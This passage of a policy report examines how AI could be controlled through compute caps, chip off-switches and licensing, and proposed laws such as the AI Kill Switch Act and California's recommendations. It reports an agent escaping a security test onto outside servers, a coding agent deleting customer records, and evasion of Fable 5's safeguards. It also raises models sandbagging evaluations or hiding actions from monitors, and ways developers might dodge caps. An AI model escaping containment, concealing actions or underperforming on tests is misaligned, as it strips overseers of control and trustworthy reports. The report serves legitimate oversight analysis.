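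Manual work avoids these shared failures, but Shelby warned that it depends on staff who stay in practice. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to displace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. An autonomy limit could slow that loss. A utility that required its engineers to make some routine decisions without AI would lose a little efficiency every day, but its staff would be better able to take over when someone switched the system off.

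## Compute caps: how they would be imposed and how long they would bind

To stop a dangerous model, officials may have to find every copy of it. A cap on training would avoid that search by keeping anyone from making the model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Later proposals add specific numbers and ways to verify compliance.

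### What the main proposals would forbid

These proposals measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A training cap limits the total number of operations, and a running cap limits the number per second (FLOP/s).

A cap forbids anything above it, while a threshold only triggers a duty, such as reporting a training run to a regulator. Anthony Aguirre proposes both in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a much stricter regime, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call their ban a "Strict Threshold", though it works as a cap.

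| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training that triggers duties | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: report it | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP: get approval and accept monitoring |
| Forbidden training | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Running a model | Report above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; forbidden above 10²⁰ | Existing models may keep running |
| Groups of chips | Regular remote permission for clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | More than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored buildings |

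Aguirre set his training cap above the size of any model that existed when he wrote. He intends it to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he accepts that a cap this high probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on strict legal liability and safety regulation for that. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the limit should be low. MIRI's *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists the tools a government would need to enforce a limit but doesn't set a number.

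The two caps would begin to bind at different times. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computing power used to train the biggest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, developers would reach Aguirre's cap within about 17 months. MIRI's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would immediately forbid new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), neither of which was the most capable model of its time.

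Aguirre's running cap would affect few systems. He estimates that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, so his cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would allow about 100,000 chips. One copy of a frontier model needs only a few, so the cap would restrict huge groups of connected copies but not the single agent deleting customer records in the earlier example.

The limit of 16 chips in the MIRI proposal makes sense as a way to enforce the training cap. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and is in use half the time, someone with a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the training cap of 10²⁴.

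### How inspectors would check

Regulators would first have to agree on what to count. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including those used to prepare its data and to train any other model that helped teach it. He leaves out discarded failed attempts. A developer who builds on an existing model would have to add the computations that went into the original.

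Aguirre suggests building several checks into the chips, each of which would hold a secret key for signing messages:

- **Location.** A station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away.
- **Connections.** The chip communicates only with chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
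- **Metering.** The chip enforces the metered licences described earlier.
- **Attested training.** The chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation that went into a model.

Most of the mechanisms for enforcing a compute cap are not ready. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives its lowest readiness rating to location tracking and enforcement built into chips, meaning that they lack even working prototypes. It gives its highest rating to inspecting data centres and restricting what they do. A cap imposed soon would therefore rely mainly on in-person inspections and records of who bought the chips.

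Cloud companies could make a compute cap easier to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in a small number of large data centres that inspectors can find, and the cloud company could refuse a training job that exceeded the cap. However, small companies would depend on a few cloud providers, which could cut them off.

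A developer might still split the work. If ten cloud companies each hosted a tenth of a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, each would see only 10²⁴. The companies could compare records, but that wouldn't help with clusters hidden from inspectors. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that split training produces, though he warns that skilled opponents might evade these checks.

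If rival countries don't trust any of these checks, Barnett's last resort is for each to switch off its AI chips and let the other's inspectors confirm they are off. Nobody could then use existing models either, so a cap on new models could become a shutdown if verification failed.

### One chip feature for a cap and an off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that could enforce either a shutdown or a compute cap. It contains thousands of small security circuits, each with a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. A valid licence adds to the counter and every operation subtracts from it. When the counter reaches zero, the circuit blocks a small but essential part of the chip's work.

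A regulator could use licences to impose a cap by issuing a fixed total and then stopping, or use them as an off-switch by renewing them routinely but refusing during an emergency. Petrie designed the chip to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location is unknown and whose owner has disconnected it from the internet.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the circuits would cover about 0.5% of an H100. A thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts they control. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a cheaper version could work on some existing chips with new built-in software, possibly within a year. But someone with the right equipment could defeat it by tampering with the chip.

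Nvidia objected publicly in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would create a single point of failure for hackers to exploit. Petrie's design addresses part of this objection. The chips don't need to hold any secret that a hacker could extract, each licence could require approval from several independent parties, and different batches of chips could use different keys. Aguirre adds that owners can already lock a stolen phone remotely. That comparison is only partly convincing, because someone other than the owner would decide when to stop these chips.

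The remaining danger is an attack on whoever issues the licences. A hacker who stole the keys could run chips without permission. Destroying every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently, and blocking the licences could stop them for a while. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop anyone's work.

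Longer licences make the off-switch slower. If each licence lasts three days, a chip may keep running for three days after the regulator refuses to renew the licence. If the chip instead needed a message every minute, as in Mark Nitzberg's version, it would stop almost at once, but it would also stop whenever the connection failed for more than a minute. A three-day delay matters much less for a training cap, because a run that takes months can't get far in that time. Chip licensing therefore seems better suited to enforcing a cap than to stopping a fast attack.

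### How quickly a fixed cap stops working

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that now needs *k* times the cap will fit under it after

ln *k* / ln *r* years.

If the need falls threefold a year, a model ten times over the cap fits under it in about 2.1 years.

Scher and colleagues use this threefold rate, which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the threefold figure, now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually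 be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how it averaged them. It forecast a rate of about 20-fold for the following year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until a model 10 times over the cap fits | Time until a model 100 times over fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
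| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 years | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6 years) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) | 18 months (10 months to 6.6 years) |

None of these estimates is very reliable. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, and tests of ability become too easy within a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from twofold to 400-fold with one method, which it described as quite unreliable. A government that uses a cap to keep a particular ability out of reach would be wise to review the cap every few months.

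The running cap would also weaken as models became more efficient. Tadepalli (2026) combines four estimates of this trend in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, giving most attention to the computing needed to run a model that reaches a fixed test score. His central figure is equivalent to a 2.5-fold efficiency gain each year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. At the central rate, a system held to 10²⁰ FLOP/s could do about six times as much work after two years.

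Cheaper hardware makes hidden training more affordable, though it doesn't change a cap on total operations. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. If the computation needed to train an equivalent model also falls threefold a year, enough hardware to train it would cost about $25,000 two years later.

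### Two ways around a training cap

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT but took only 3% as much computation to train. If a cap counted only the computation used to train the small model, a model like this could fit under it even if the original had taken 30 times the limit. At the threefold annual rate, that equals about three years of progress at once.

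Aguirre's method of counting closes this gap in principle, because it counts the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. But an inspector applying it would have to know where the training data came from, and a developer could collect a large model's answers through an ordinary account and present them as text written by people.

Distillation also makes MIRI's high estimate of efficiency gains harder to apply to a worldwide cap. The estimate covers "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less compute developers need to reach an ability that somebody has already achieved. Some developers catch up by training their models on the outputs of a larger one. If a cap kept anyone from building the larger model, they couldn't do this, and progress might be slower. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so a government can't rely on that slowdown.

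The second way around a cap on training compute is to use more computation when the model runs. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, on some tests, models that reason before answering were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. It also reports that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A cap set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.

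AISI's hacking tests, described earlier, showed the same pattern. With a budget 20 times larger, models completed tasks about seven times as long without any new training. A training cap therefore needs to be paired with a limit on running models, but Aguirre's limit on running is far too high to prevent one agent from thinking for longer.

### Whether a cap would slow its own decline

Some of the measured gains in efficiency may depend on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

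If most progress depended on growing computing power in this way, a cap would last longer than the table suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that apparent past gains would have been much smaller without that growth. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of even MIRI's cap, so the result may not hold for large models. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap would do little to prevent improvements of that kind.

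A general slowdown in computing would have a wider effect, because researchers also use chips to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which amounts to a 48-fold increase over two years. At half that growth rate, the increase would be about sevenfold. The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own development, an assumption that looks less safe now than in 2025.

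### AI that designs better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. They also recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best expert on each problem.

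Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what they achieved in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

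These experiments would be legal under both proposals. Forty hours on an H100 is at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the amount that would require approval under MIRI's treaty. Under a cap on large training runs, AI could still look for ways to make small ones more powerful.

If more efficient experiments doubled the pace of discovery, the computation needed for a given ability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the cap in the earlier example would last just over one year instead of two. The real effect is probably smaller, because improvements get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

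*TasteVal* gives reasons for caution. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to how quickly they reached them, has improved at a steady rate. The researchers classified 540 submissions and found no newly invented methods, though the human submissions contained none either. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, as often happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half.

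*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence, from a test called InnovationEval, that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. AI seems likely to speed up the ordinary improvements that weaken a compute cap before it makes the rare discovery that would render the cap useless.

### What a cap costs

In the earlier cost example, a limit cost 15 a year and cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 4%. Suppose this limit were a compute cap that nobody lowered, and after 2.1 years a dangerous system could fit under it. The yearly chance of an incident would then return to 10%, and the average cost over five years would be about 90 a year, compared with 100 for no control. If the computation needed fell tenfold a year, the average would be 103 a year, slightly worse than no control.

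A regulator can keep a cap effective by lowering it, and Aguirre would let an international agency do this. But at the threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁵ in just over four years. The cap would then prohibit developers from training models of a size that they only had to report at the start.

MIRI would also restrict research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The restrictions would seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and they would be much less effective if AI could do the research itself.

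The largest loss from a cap is hard to measure because it consists of AI abilities that nobody gets to use. If computing for the largest models would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a developer held at a constant level would have a 25th as much after two years as it would without the cap. Some of the lost abilities would have been dangerous, and some might have helped find medicines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of useful abilities and the burden on industry and financial markets but don't estimate either. They would let existing models keep running and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Aguirre expects AI tools to remain an enormous industry under his caps.

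A country that acted alone would bear these costs for little benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### What a cap reaches that a stop does not

A cap can prevent a model from existing, which no off-switch can do. Once a model exists, the computers that can run it are harder to find than those that trained it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The developer also can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy, since ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

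A cap also applies to models that hide their faults, because it doesn't depend on how they behave. Someone has to see a problem before using a kill switch, and a model that behaves well in every test gives them no reason to use it. But a cap would block a safe model that was too large and allow a deceptive one that was small enough.

Aguirre's plan prohibits models above the cap. Systems below it still need other controls, so the plan requires the most capable of them to have a kill switch that nobody can remove. As efficiency improves, more of the dangerous systems will fall below the cap, so controlling them will depend more on the switch each year unless the cap comes down.

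## What proposed laws require

No American law yet guarantees that an AI company can switch off its own models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made this point in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, the July announcement of the AI Kill Switch Act. Lawmakers and officials have made several proposals to change this, which differ in whether they would require a way to shut AI systems down, limits on them, or both.

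| Proposal or law | Stop | Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Companies must keep one, and the government may order its use | Throttling and similar measures, in response to a warning or incident | Introduced in July |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Developers must have one before training starts | No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The governor vetoed it |
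| California's November recommendations | Companies must show they have one, and the state may order its use | A power to cap AI that designs its own successor | Legislators can propose bills from December 7 |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | The government may block dangerous models | The government may require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Sanders–Casar bill (US Congress) | None needed for models that nobody builds | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Introduced |
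| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems need a stop button or similar | Two people must confirm certain identifications | Law since 2024 |

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at the market price of cloud computing.

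The Act covers a company only if it operates such a system or a product that contains one, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small firms, but it also exempts a new company that has trained a very powerful model and hasn't yet sold much.

The $100 million threshold will cover less over time unless someone lowers it. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip in use half the time, $100 million buys roughly 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and computing becomes 1.5 times cheaper, matching a model that costs $400 million to train today will cost about $89 million next year. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, which could correct for both trends, but the bill doesn't say whether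 to raise or lower the threshold.

### What a company would have to be able to do

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a company to be able to stop inference; end users' access; suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk; and shut the system down.

The ability to suspend a pattern of use is the most precise of the four, and in June it might have spared most users of Fable 5 the full shutdown. Its precision is limited by how well the company can recognise the pattern.

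Under the Act, the Secretary must consider requiring the graduated controls described earlier, such as throttling or a move to a backup, but may then require only the four basic abilities. This is weaker than the sponsors' announcement, which describes the Act as requiring the ability to throttle a system as well as to suspend it or shut it down.

The graduated controls are the only part of the Act that could take effect before an incident. They would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, whereas the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident has occurred. If the Secretary left the controls out, a company would still be free to throttle a suspicious system, but nobody would have checked that it was able to.

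The Act also sets no maximum response time, requires no drills, and calls for an audit only after a company has carried out an emergency order. Reliability appeared to matter far more than the cost of the switch in the earlier cost model, yet a company could satisfy this law for years with a switch it had never tested. The Secretary could add tests by rule, since the Act requires a working capability and gives the department power to investigate. But the rules are due within 90 days of enactment and the voluntary shutdown standards within 180, so companies would have to comply before the government had published its advice on how to do so.

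### What would count as an incident

The Act lists four kinds of incident that would allow an emergency order:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
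- A *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires that someone has been harmed. The others could serve as early warnings, letting the government act before a slow harm became serious. For example, a system that hides its actions from its monitors may be dangerous even if it hasn't damaged anything yet.

The last category is very broad. The coding agent that deletes customer records after misreading a clean-up task is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. If it ran on a covered model, the developer might have to report the deletions to the Department of Homeland Security, and the Secretary could issue an order. The main limit on the Secretary under the Act is that any order must be proportionate to the incident. Ending the session would be a proportionate response to a single faulty session.

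### The two incidents behind the bill

Lieu's office says the Act addresses the problems caused by the attack on Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models under export law. It isn't clear that the text covers either event.

All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026, Reuters) reports that OpenAI's agent went rogue during a security test. A company could argue that everything the agent did was part of that test.

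The exclusion probably ended when the agents got out. The Act defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the Act doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers might spend days on the question while an attack continued. Lawmakers could settle this with one sentence ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

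Some exclusion is reasonable. Researchers often test whether models resist shutdown, and without an exclusion, companies would have to report every failed test as an incident. They might then run fewer tests.

The case of Fable 5 is more doubtful. Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, but Fable hadn't resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and there was no known harm on the scale the Act requires. The government could have argued that the model behaved contrary to its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the Act's examples of lost control. Anthropic could have replied that the researchers were testing the model. Lieu's office says the Act covers deployed models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak guardrails are not among the four triggers. An official with the same worry next year might well use export law again, since the Act doesn't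 change those powers.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so even a clear incident may not reach the government in time. If OpenAI became aware of the incident through the alert on July 19, its report would have been due by August 3, three weeks after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. OpenAI disclosed the incident within days, but the law is supposed to work for companies that don't want to disclose incidents.

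### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records of what the system did, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance and report to Congress.

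A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue.

If the Act had applied to the order Anthropic received on June 12, the company would have had to petition for reconsideration by June 14 and would have had an answer by June 19 at the latest. The actual process took longer, and the government didn't lift the last controls until June 30. But 48 hours leaves little time to test weaker models, which is how Anthropic got its best evidence. A company that missed that deadline would have to rely on the court.

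An order has no expiry date, and the Act doesn't say what a company must do to get it lifted. US stock exchanges resume trading 15 minutes after a halt unless the market has fallen by 20%. An order to stop an AI system could similarly lapse after a week unless the Secretary renewed it with reasons. This would limit the harm from a false alarm and give officials a reason to keep examining the evidence. But in a real emergency, a distracted government might let an order lapse.

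Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the larger fine with less than half of that. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce compliance, which might matter more to such a company than the fine.

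Minor violations and technical defects don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This encourages companies to look for faults in their switches. It could also excuse a company whose switch failed when it was needed, if a court accepted that the fault was a technical defect.

### Copies that the company doesn't run

The Act requires a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology, but doesn't say whether that includes copies on other people's machines. If it does, no covered company could release an open-weight model, because nobody can switch off every downloaded copy. Otherwise, the switch stops only the company's own copies. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, so the drafters seem to have noticed the problem and left it for later.

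The Act might reach some open-weight copies through cloud companies. A large provider that sells access to somebody else's model operates that model and offers it to third parties, so it could be a covered company if the model brings in enough revenue. It would then need a kill switch for the copies it hosts. The Act would not cover a criminal running the same model on a few rented machines.

The case that Colgan and colleagues at Brown University imagined also falls largely outside the Act. Their rogue agent ran on a licensed model that a mid-sized firm had fine-tuned and put on leased machines. The Act would cover the model's developer, but the developer couldn't reach the firm's copy. The firm could, but it probably wouldn't earn enough to be covered. The Act allows orders only against covered companies, even though, as Feldgoise and colleagues stressed, the organisation able to stop a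 system may not be the developer.

### California's return to the kill switch

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) dealt with this more clearly two years earlier. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model and any modified versions, but only those that the developer controlled. A developer could therefore release a model's weights without violating the requirement, even though it couldn't shut down copies held by others.

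SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out very large clusters of chips to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. These companies could then have cut off the computing power if the developer was unwilling to act or had lost control of its own systems.

The bill required both a kill switch and limits on developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers had to have safety protocols in place before training, assess risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

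Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act because its threshold of $100 million in computing costs is close to SB 1047's.

The kill switch then disappeared from California's plans for a while. The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto kept the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

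Newsom revived the idea on September 18, 2026, after the summer's incidents, with an executive order that drew on parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order told state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law, but it didn't require any company to install a switch. The recommendations were to include a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" (*Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). The federal bill doesn't provide for such continuous checking.

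The agencies published their recommendations on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, and would give it the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.

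Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Making it a last resort should reduce false alarms. But in July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing and had not refused to stop them. The power would better fit a case like June's, when Anthropic's chief executive reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable.

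Another recommendation, to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, may improve response time more. Counted from the July 19 alert, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 21 instead of August 3. Neither deadline would have helped before the alert, so faster detection would have saved more time than faster reporting.

The recommendations also call for a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Because this cap would limit what AI may do rather than how much computing power it uses, it could cover small experiments that a cap on large training runs would allow. Companies would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would give the state something to measure.

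The phrase "without human input" could make the cap easy to avoid. A company might have an engineer approve each step of an otherwise automated process, and the engineer might approve nearly everything, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did. A useful rule would need to specify how much a person must understand and decide, or else limit the computing that automated research may use.

Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that independent auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. One of the recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them.

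Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He singled out incident reporting and shutdown authority, so shutdown rules may advance faster than compute limits.

If Congress and California both passed their proposed laws, either government could order the same company to stop. As in a chemical plant with two shutdown systems, either of which can halt production, this would make a missed emergency less likely but an unnecessary shutdown more likely.

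### Stop buttons in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires both kinds of control, though for different systems from those in the American bills. It covers high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Developers must design these systems so that a person can ignore or reverse their output and can halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement resembles the controlled stop that engineers use for heavy machines, and none of the American proposals has an equivalent.

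Article 14 also limits the autonomy of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law also requires developers to help supervisors avoid relying too much on the system's output, but it can't ensure that the second person checks more carefully than the first.

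These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses. A separate part of the Act lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, in effect stopping its sale in Europe. A recall wouldn't necessarily stop the model from running elsewhere.

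The UK government has refused to take a specific power to shut down AI systems. In an extreme case it might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. These regulations expire after 30 days. Parliament wrote the Act with floods, epidemics and attacks in mind, so it is uncertain how well it would work against an AI system running in another country.

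### Bills that would slow or pause development

Several proposals in Congress would regulate AI systems before they are in use. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, manage risks and undergo continuing assessment. These duties would depend on the developer's size. *Transformer* reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) that a revised version of the bill would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

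*Transformer* reports that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

Unlike a fixed compute cap, a limit on growth in ability would not automatically weaken as training became more efficient, because it would apply to what models can do, however their developers achieved it. But ability is hard to measure. Tests quickly become outdated, and a company could keep a strong model for internal use or have it perform badly when the government tested it. Evaluators inside the company might catch this, which may be why the draft contains both the limit and the evaluators.

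Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace Tadepalli reported, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow about 18-fold before the government could limit anything.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Of these proposals, it is the clearest example of restricting AI rather than relying on the ability to shut it off. It would also cause the largest ongoing loss, since people would go without whatever useful abilities the paused models would have had. If other countries didn't join, the safety gain might be brief. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

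A kill switch is politically easier to support than limits on AI development, because a lawmaker can back one without telling any company to build less. President Trump has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", as Kuang reports, yet he has expressed support for a kill switch. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, presents it as a way to keep control while AI advances.

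Some supporters want the Act to lead to further measures. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which also advocates a cap on computing power, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said that the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI would need further work. His view fits the evidence on irreversible harm better than the idea that a kill switch is enough. However, a law that reassures the public could make further measures harder to pass.

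Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the Act between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who should be able to order a stop

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier argue in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that lawmakers who want kill switches have left dangerously unclear who may use one, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses all three questions, some better than others. It authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to use a kill switch. It allows anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown, but gives little guidance on choosing between them. Its list of incidents that justify using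 one is specific about deaths and damage but vague about loss of control.

Critics on the right fear that a government would misuse this discretion. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the bill would let officials shut AI down "on a whim". An administration might use the power to threaten a company that had criticised it, or to favour a competitor. The threat alone could work, because a few weeks offline would cost a large developer far more than most fines.

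The supporters' best reply is that the government already has this power, with fewer restraints. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare about the Fable order, explained that the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without first consulting the public. He considered the order's legal basis at least plausible, unlike that of the government's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it and by what standard.

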